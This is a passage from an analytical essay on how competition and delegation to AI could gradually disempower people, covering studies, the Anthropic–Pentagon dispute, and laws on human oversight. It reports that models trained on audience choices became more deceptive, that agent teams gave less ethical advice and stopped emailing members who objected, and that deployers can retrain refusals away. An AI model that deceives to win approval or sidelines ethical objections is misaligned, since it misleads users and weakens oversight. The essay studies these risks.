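These examples are weaker than they first appear. Another commenter noted that kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, American colonists fought a war of independence, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way with those examples in mind. The closest parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while others surrender, but gradual disempowerment was supposed to differ from that kind of takeover. The aristocrats' case fits better, because their share of wealth fell without anyone having to overthrow them. But they could have copied the industrialists,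 and some did. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines. With faithful AI advisers, more aristocrats might have made similar investments.

Kulveit's point about institutions is harder to answer. The strategy-stealing assumption applies to whoever the AI system serves, and a system that serves a ministry or a corporation may not serve any particular person. The shareholders Christiano describes keep their power because their firm's AI works for them. If it works for the firm's survival and growth instead, it could be perfectly faithful to the firm and still leave no person in control.

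### What representing everyone's values would add

A faithful delegate helps people keep the share of resources they already have. If one person owns 90% of the wealth, 99 others share the remaining 10%, and each has an equally good AI system to invest for them, the split stays at 90 to 10. Someone who owns nothing and can no longer earn a wage gains very little from a faithful investor. An AI system that knew the values of all 100 people perfectly would not change the split either, unless it had authority over the richest person's wealth.

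Representation could still help people who have some other kind of power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests. It might read every bill, notice when a change in the law weakened its user's rights, and coordinate with other people's systems before a vote. This would help citizens who lack the time to follow politics. But it works only while elections still decide who governs, and the gradual disempowerment thesis is partly about states losing their reasons to listen to citizens.

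A firm's AI system could instead give weight to the interests of workers and the public as well as those of its owners. It would protect people who own nothing, but at some cost to the firm. A rival whose system served only its owners would avoid that cost, and the question would again be how large the cost is and whether it lasts.

An AI system could also serve everyone's values without leaving everyone with power. It might run an economy so well that people got what they wanted, while nobody could challenge its decisions or replace it. A supporter of pluralistic alignment could answer that people value having a say, so a system that represented them perfectly would protect their ability to overrule it. That is a good answer if the system has no rivals. Under competition, keeping that ability could slow the system down, and the people it represents would have to decide how much speed to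 give up for it.

### Which values can wait

In a 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the question of whether human labour can compete from the question of whether human values can. Parents who hire a security guard rely on the guard's labour, but their own values direct it and their children benefit from it. Carlsmith expects AI to outperform people in almost all work eventually, and thinks that only severe limits on competition could keep human labour important in the long run. Even if people lost their jobs, human values could still direct the AI systems that do the work.

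Even then, pursuing human values may put people at a competitive disadvantage. Part of the disadvantage comes from making an AI system follow those values at all. The two sides in the two-team exchange expected this part to be either one-time or permanent, and better alignment methods could reduce it, perhaps to nothing. The rest comes from what the values demand. For example, an honest firm's AI system will not lie even where lying would be profitable. A perfect alignment method does not remove this part, because the system is following its principal's values correctly.

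The banks' owners face a cost of this second kind, because the expense comes from their wish to have a person approve each loan. Their rival has dropped that approval, so they cannot copy its method and keep what they value. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore works much better for goals that can wait than for goals about how decisions are made now. Owners who mainly want to pass on wealth, or to build hospitals one day, can delegate everything now and spend the proceeds later.

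Carlsmith also distinguishes outcomes that every competitor would rather avoid from contests in which good values lose to others. An arms race is an outcome of the first kind, since both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and Critch's boards abandoning their meetings is another. Everyone involved has a reason to agree on something better, although agreeing may be difficult. Contests between values are harder to resolve. Carlsmith imagines competitors with "locust-like" value systems, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a competitor would refuse a deal to slow down because it wants the race. Other competitors might have an advantage because they reflect less, do not mind causing suffering, or do not need to protect fragile human bodies.

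A firm that reinvests everything and pays nothing to anyone would be a mild version of such a competitor. A firm that answers to people has to spend something on them at some point, so it grows a little more slowly. In the discussion of the production web, Christiano thought the necessary loss of efficiency was very small, even over extremely long periods. Critch agreed about the long run but expected ruthless competitors to gain a much larger advantage early on, before cautious ones could organise.

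Carlsmith admits that the locust example is somewhat rigged, because the critic can choose whichever values would beat good ones. A real contest might never produce a competitor with exactly those values. The example also concerns rivals spreading through space in the very distant future, so it has little bearing on banks in the next ten years. But the usual remedy for a competitor that refuses every deal is to keep it from arising or growing, and Carlsmith finds the amount of control this could require frightening in itself. That control might produce a tyranny, or a society that stops learning.

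### What each side would have to show

The claim that people lose power even to faithful delegates needs evidence that keeping control of AI systems puts owners at a lasting disadvantage. Evidence that firms do better without human approval of each decision is not enough, since owners can give up that approval and still keep the right to set goals and replace the system. The evidence would have to compare firms whose owners keep that right with firms whose owners give it up. If the second group pulled ahead year after year, even though both groups started with equally faithful AI systems, the defender of the two-team example would be right about the trend. The stronger claim that everyone loses power, including presidents and major shareholders, also needs an explanation of why a small group of well-informed people would let it happen. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests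 part of an explanation. Leaders may accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI systems do as they please afterwards, and each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse.

Supporters of the opposing claim, that faithful delegation leaves people in power, need evidence that AI systems remain faithful through many generations of successors without frequent correction. They also need evidence that the formal rights of owners and voters still work when AI systems supply the information and propose the options. A board that has never tried to reverse its AI system's decisions does not know whether it can. If the claim is about people in general, supporters also have to show how people without property would keep any influence. At the time of the exchange, most Americans had no legal way to buy shares in leading private AI companies such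 as OpenAI, and good financial advice would not have changed that.

Some of this evidence could come from ordinary companies. Researchers could record how often boards overrule AI decisions, how long the reversals take to carry out, and how much they reduce the firm's sales. Few reversals would fit both accounts, because boards may be satisfied with the decisions or may have stopped checking them. It would be evidence against the objection if boards tried to change course and could not, or lost customers to rivals every time they did.

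## How buyers' choice of AI models weakens values that cost them money

An AI system that gives weight to borrowers' interests could stop a bank from treating them badly, but the bank chooses which system to use. Suppose a lending system will not steer borrowers towards needlessly expensive loans, which costs the bank £200,000 a year in lost interest. Even if the developer built in that value on purpose and the system applies it perfectly, the bank can rewrite the system's instructions, train it further on examples of profitable advice, or buy another one. The bank would earn back a switching cost of £500,000 in two and a half years, or £50,000 in three months.

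The bank's owners may care enough about fair treatment to accept the loss. If a rival's owners do not, the rival has £200,000 more a year to spend on winning customers. This pressure applies only to values that cost the deployer money. A bank usually gains from a system that protects customers' data or reports bad loans accurately to managers, and developers can compete to offer these qualities.

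### Training a model on what people choose

A deployer can end up with a less honest model without wanting one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less truthful. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Both are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so anyone can run and retrain them. In the sales setting, a model wrote two pitches for a real Amazon product based on its description. In the election setting, it wrote campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and in the social media setting it wrote posts from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life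 stories, who commented on both versions and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. The baseline was the same model before this training. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for false or harmful content.

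In the headline results, 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement measure how far a trained model's win rate against the baseline rose above 50%, not growth in actual sales or votes. For example, "6.3% more sales" means that simulated customers preferred the model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The headline figures for sales and elections also combine results from different models or training methods, while the table pairs results from the same run, all with text feedback.

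| Setting and model | Wins against the baseline | False or deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social media posts. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in all three checks the rate of false posts roughly tripled after training. In one example, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The rise in deceptive sales pitches is much less certain. In two of the three checks, Llama's rate was the same before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

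El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by traits such as age, sex and income, instead of by life stories. Deceptive marketing and populist campaign language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

The simulation shows that training on customers' choices can make a model less honest even when its instructions tell it to be truthful. It does not show how often this happens in business, or whether dishonest firms keep their advantage. If a smartwatch case turned out not to be made of silicone, as one trained model had claimed it was, the simulated customers could not return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This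 confirmed that the pitches were more persuasive, but the test did not measure how buyers would react to discovering a false claim.

In one sense, the trained models represented people better, because they had learned what the audience would pick. So when people cannot check what a model tells them, it can match their choices more closely while serving their interests less well.

Developers can prevent some of this retraining. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election material. El and Zou found no comparable limit on training for sales or engagement. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot enforce such a limit.

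### Dividing a task among agents

A deployer can also weaken a model's values without retraining it. Großmann argues that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole, drawing on an experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to an "AI organization", a group of agents with different roles that ran on the same model.

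Ten of the tasks were requests for business advice, based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One was about how a regional bank could expand and raise its profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents had to build software. One was a news recommendation system built from a collection of articles in which false stories attracted more views, and the other was a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

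The difference was largest on the business advice tasks, where organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1. The ethics score measured how well the advice followed principles from Claude's constitution. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also rated the organisations' proposals less ethical.

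The transcripts suggest two reasons why teams of agents gave less ethical advice than single agents. Team members with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended to leave ethics out, while a single agent saw the whole problem. When a team member raised concerns or refused to take part, the others often stopped emailing it and finished without it. Refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap, because single agents' advice was also less harmful when they did not refuse.

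Better training closed much of the gap between organisations and single agents. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, organisations were almost as ethical as single agents on the business advice and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both became more ethical, but the gap did not shrink. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models.

The newer organisations also lost most of their business advantage. By the study's estimates, an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored almost 0.6 lower on business value than one of Opus 4.1 agents on the business advice tasks. On these tasks, improving the model's values made it less attractive to a buyer who did not share them, and a buyer who cared only about the score would have had a reason to keep the older model. Real buyers would care about more than the score, since a firm that followed advice modelled on illegal conduct might face the same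 penalties, and newer models may be more capable in other ways.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States government replaced a supplier, Anthropic, over limits on how the government could use its AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limit on autonomous warfare would in effect have kept a human involved when weapons kill.

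In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every AI contract.

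The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

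Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon sent formal notice the following week.

On 1 May, nine weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies to use their AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Oracle joined them a few hours later. If the January order applied to these agreements, the companies accepted the clause that Anthropic had rejected.

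Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it, and that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to blacklist a company that would not let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to a Reuters report in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down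 unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The panel's ruling stands until the full court decides.

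Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's limits, because the Constitution may protect a developer from punishment for its views but does not require customers to buy from it. Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims, but noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

The dispute is only partial evidence about competition. Lin's findings suggest that officials acted partly out of anger at a critic, and the evidence does not show that the Pentagon feared falling behind a rival state if it accepted the two limits. The government's need for good models also gave Anthropic some leverage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its more capable Mythos model, news outlets reported that the National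 Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Neither the talks nor the reported use shows that the government had accepted Anthropic's limits.

### Whether an AI system can refuse

Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, which the company had no technical means to enforce. If an AI system itself refused a task, the refusal would not depend on a contract. People in government have sometimes stopped abuses of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, an elite unit of the Soviet security service refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

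Anthropic's published constitution for Claude applies this idea to AI. It says that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, the systems' refusals could replace part of the check on power that people used to provide.

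Refusing an order works less well when the person giving it can easily find someone else to carry it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI system that refuses inside a classified network has no comparable way to resign in public.

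AI systems are also easier to replace than people. A large minority of soldiers can sometimes stop an order by refusing it, but a government that uses AI needs only one willing model, which it can copy as often as it likes. Suppose ten developers offer models that are good enough for a task, and each model independently has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

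The customer can also ask the developer to remove a refusal. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for its work. This was sensible, since a health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But the same process could remove a refusal that protects the public, if the customer is important enough and the developer agrees.

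A reputation for refusing can cost a developer business. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Katsas was concerned that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A military with this concern has a reason to prefer models that refuse less often, even if it never intends to give an unlawful order.

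If every suitable model refused, buyers could not avoid the refusal by switching models. In the game with two banks, if no available system will approve a loan without a person's agreement, neither bank can delegate. Both keep their loan officers, and each gets 60 points instead of 50. If only one bank's system refuses and the bank keeps using it, that bank loses customers to its rival.

For a model's refusal to constrain deployers, the task must require abilities that only the leading models have. Lending does not, because banks have long approved loans with simple scoring programs that cannot object. Every leading developer would also have to train its models to refuse, including the versions made for special customers. And deployers would have to have no way around the refusal, such as retraining the model or splitting the task into parts that look harmless.

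Open-weight models make these conditions harder to meet. Großmann cites research by Dev and colleagues, who found that removing safety training from such models takes relatively little effort compared with making them more capable in biology. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by a year, a refusal by all leading developers delays a determined deployer by about a year. That delay might stop a coup, which can succeed or fail within days, but it would do much less against a gradual loss of influence over decades.

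If all the leading models refused a task, the few companies that develop them would hold something close to a veto, even though nobody elected them. People who trust their government more than AI companies could reasonably object. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A mistaken refusal could also affect every user at once, because all copies of a model follow the same training, whereas officers who refuse an order each make a separate judgment.

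Reliable refusals by AI models would not prevent most delegation of decisions to them. The constitution's argument concerns illegitimate seizures of power, and a bank that lets software approve loans is not seizing power. Each decision to remove a person from an ordinary task can be legal and harmless by itself, so to prevent it, a model would have to object to something that its user, and perhaps the borrower, wants. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against governments that use AI to coerce citizens than against firms that gradually stop asking people for approval.

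### Why competition between models can help their users

Competition between AI developers can also improve how well models serve their users. Collina, Goel and colleagues proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) that a person who consults several imperfectly aligned models can do as well as someone with a perfectly aligned one.

In one example, a doctor asks AI models which drug to prescribe, and each drug's manufacturer provides one of the models. Every manufacturer wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Drug A cures 70% of patients with a condition, and drug B cures 50%. Company A's payoff is the cure rate, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes A and minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes B. Company B's payoff is the cure rate, plus 0.3 for B and minus 0.3 for A. The sales motives cancel out, so the average of the two payoffs is the cure rate, which is what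 the doctor cares about.

For this condition, company A gains by giving the doctor the true figures, because the doctor then prescribes A. For conditions where B works better, company B gains by telling the truth. So the doctor learns which drug is better even though neither model represents the doctor.

The theorem needs a condition on the providers' goals. Let u be the user's payoff and U₁ to U_k the payoffs of k providers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

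|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world, where ε is a small error. In other words, some weighted mixture of the providers' goals must come close to the user's goal. This becomes easier to satisfy as providers become more diverse.

The result also requires providers to commit in advance to how their models will behave. It describes an equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its model alone. In the simplest version, any provider could offer a model that leads the user to the best decision. Since no provider would gain by switching to that model, each must already do at least as well as it would if the user made that decision. The user's payoff is close to a weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so it is at most 2ε below what the best decision would give.

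Collina and colleagues also prove a version in which the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. To check whether a mixture can be better than its parts, they wrote a prompt to stand for a person's moral judgments and had a language model rephrase it 100 times. Mixtures of the rephrased versions matched the original prompt's judgments on 1,000 ethical scenarios much better than any single version did. But the errors in the rephrased versions varied randomly, and random errors are more likely to cancel out than a bias that providers share for commercial reasons.

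In this model, the user chooses between AI systems knowing how each will behave. El and Zou's simulated customers could not check the pitches, so competition for their approval sometimes rewarded false claims. Competition between AI systems is more likely to help buyers who can compare results, such as a hospital that tests several diagnostic systems on past cases, than buyers who see only a persuasive message.

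The theorem also describes one user and many providers, with no rival users. If the user is a bank, competition between developers gives the bank a system that serves its goals. Borrowers benefit only as far as the bank cares about them or needs their business. If the bank's owners would rather delegate decisions to AI than lose customers to a rival, the theorem predicts that they will get a system that helps them delegate well.

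The condition on goals may fail when the decision is whether to delegate. A provider that charges for use usually earns more when its customers hand more work to its systems. If all providers share that interest, no mixture of their goals cancels it out, and the theorem no longer guarantees good advice to a bank deciding whether to keep its loan officers. Even if some providers profited from keeping people involved, for example by selling tools for human review, the bank would still lose revenue if it kept its officers while its rival delegated.

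## Law: changing what competitors may delegate

If a law required a person to approve every loan, neither bank in the worked model could win customers by dropping its loan officers, and each would get 60 points instead of 50. A large enough penalty for delegating would have the same effect. The law's effect would not depend on the owners' values or on which AI system they bought.

AI systems that represent people's values well might help produce laws on what competitors may delegate to AI. For that to work, people have to express what they want, public opinion has to form, politicians have to respond to it, a legislature has to pass a law, and officials have to enforce it. Better representation helps most with the first steps. If politicians already know what the public wants and do not act on it, a more accurate account of it will change little.

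### Helping people express what they want

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" helps groups find statements that all their members can support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In groups of about five, participants privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked a winner as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

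In 75 other groups, one member acted as a mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

The process also changed opinions, and agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and they had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

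Another 200 people, chosen to match the British population, used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system does not check facts, so a group with false beliefs can agree on a false statement.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain why speed matters. After patients and doctors objected to the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, public consultation took 20 years to produce a fairer formula. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds. In principle it could handle very large groups, though the experiments involved only a handful of people at a time.

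Later research found obstacles. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (May 2026) summarises the criticism that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and a language model with earlier events in which people discussed the same policies with each other. About 44% of those who talked to the model said it had changed their views. Their opinions spread further apart, whereas the earlier discussions had brought people closer together.

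According to *Habermolt* (2026), the remaining bottleneck is human attention, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow millions to be represented, but it would take people out of political discussion for the same reason that banks take loan officers out of lending.

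In Taiwan, a deliberation did lead to law. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for ideas, and 447 citizens then met online in small groups to discuss how to handle deepfakes and other false information. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the event, which ran on the university's platform. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says AI only facilitated, and participants had to convince the others at their table before an idea went forward. More than 85% were happy with the final proposals. The legislature passed related acts in May and July, and Tang says deepfake investment scams later fell by more than 94%.

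This account of a success comes from an organiser, and the fall may have had other causes. Agreement was also easy because hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements. By contrast, a law requiring banks to keep their loan officers would raise costs for every bank and probably for borrowers too.

### What people already say about human control

Opinion polls have asked people about human control of AI without using AI to do so. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 American adults, found that 64% thought so and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

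Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 people about particular decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, and who goes first for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide unsupervised, and roughly half (45% to 54%) do not want AI involved at all. The survey did not use a random sample, but its results agree with polls that did.

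In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% wanted both the AI and a human to read their scan, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% wanted only the AI. So most people say they value human involvement even when it does not make the result more accurate, which means their v in the two-bank game is above zero.

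The polls have two weaknesses as evidence of which laws people would support. First, none of the questions mentioned a drawback of human control, such as a higher interest rate or a longer wait for the scan. Second, opinions may change as people use AI more. YouGov found that 52% of people who use AI tools at least daily would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of people who never use them. Part of that gap exists because people who trust AI use it more. If using AI also builds trust, support for human control could fall as AI spreads, and a system that faithfully represented people's values would reflect that.

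### Whether politicians respond

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 51% opposed military use of AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. That same month, American forces were using Maven to suggest targets in Iran. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of concern that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Slightly fewer than half of Americans consider competition with China a high priority for AI policy, while about 80% consider human control a high priority.

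American government often departs from public opinion, and political scientists disagree about why. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They used polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. When they estimated the influence of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and organised interest groups together, they found that the affluent and the interest groups had substantial influence and people with middle incomes had almost none.

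Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Their support for policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical model could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. Gilens, in *Simulating representation*, replied that the estimates were precise enough to distinguish a tiny influence from a large one. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted outcomes instead and found that the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the policies, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those.

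Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises the related method of studying only policies on which two income groups differ by more than ten percentage points. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

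| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each type, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20 points. But if a researcher combines the types, policies with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor all have a 30% chance of adoption, so the poor seem to have no influence. As support among the affluent rises, the chance rises from 20% to 30% to 40%.

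The same figures would arise if politicians listened only to the affluent, so this does not prove that the poor have influence. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show which income group has more influence. Enns does find that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups' positions.

The dispute over whether richer Americans have more influence on policy matters less than usual for human control of AI, because large majorities in both parties support such control. A more relevant finding from Gilens and Page is that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. A committee, a chamber of Congress or a president can each block a proposal. Public support of 80% for human control therefore makes a law more likely, but still less likely than not.

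This suggests that a lack of information about people's values is not the main problem, since politicians can already read the polls. AI systems could still help turn a poll answer such as "keep AI under human control" into a rule that a court can apply. A citizens' assembly could work out which loans need an officer's approval and how much borrowers would pay for it. AI systems that read bills and alert their users before a vote could also make it riskier for politicians to ignore the public. But AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, and voters who feel this way have little reason to switch parties over the issue.

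### What existing laws require of a person

Some governments have already passed laws on human involvement in automated decisions, and the details determine how much delegation they prevent.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

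The human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on a system's risks, autonomy and context, and generally does not include approving each decision. A bank could probably comply by having a supervisor who watches its lending system and can halt it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

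These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then backed new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to forbidding delegation. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. But the exceptions are wide. A bank may automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the customer explicitly consents, as long as the customer can then ask for a person to intervene.

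California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and stricter. It applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may approve treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs those plans.

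California has been less willing to restrict employers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its requirements were so broad that they would cover harmless tools. State privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 cover automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with these rules, which require them to tell people about the technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations do not prohibit delegation, but they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so employers have a reason to keep a person involved.

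### Whether the person really decides

A rule that requires a person's approval does not guarantee that the person thinks about the decision. A bank that receives 100,000 loan applications a year needs about 30 officers if they spend half an hour on each. If they spend ten seconds on each, the work takes about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person. A person approves every loan in both cases, but with ten-second reviews the bank keeps nearly all the savings from delegating.

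ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the American insurer Cigna flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures. The report helped prompt laws such as SB 1120, which requires a doctor to consider each patient's circumstances.

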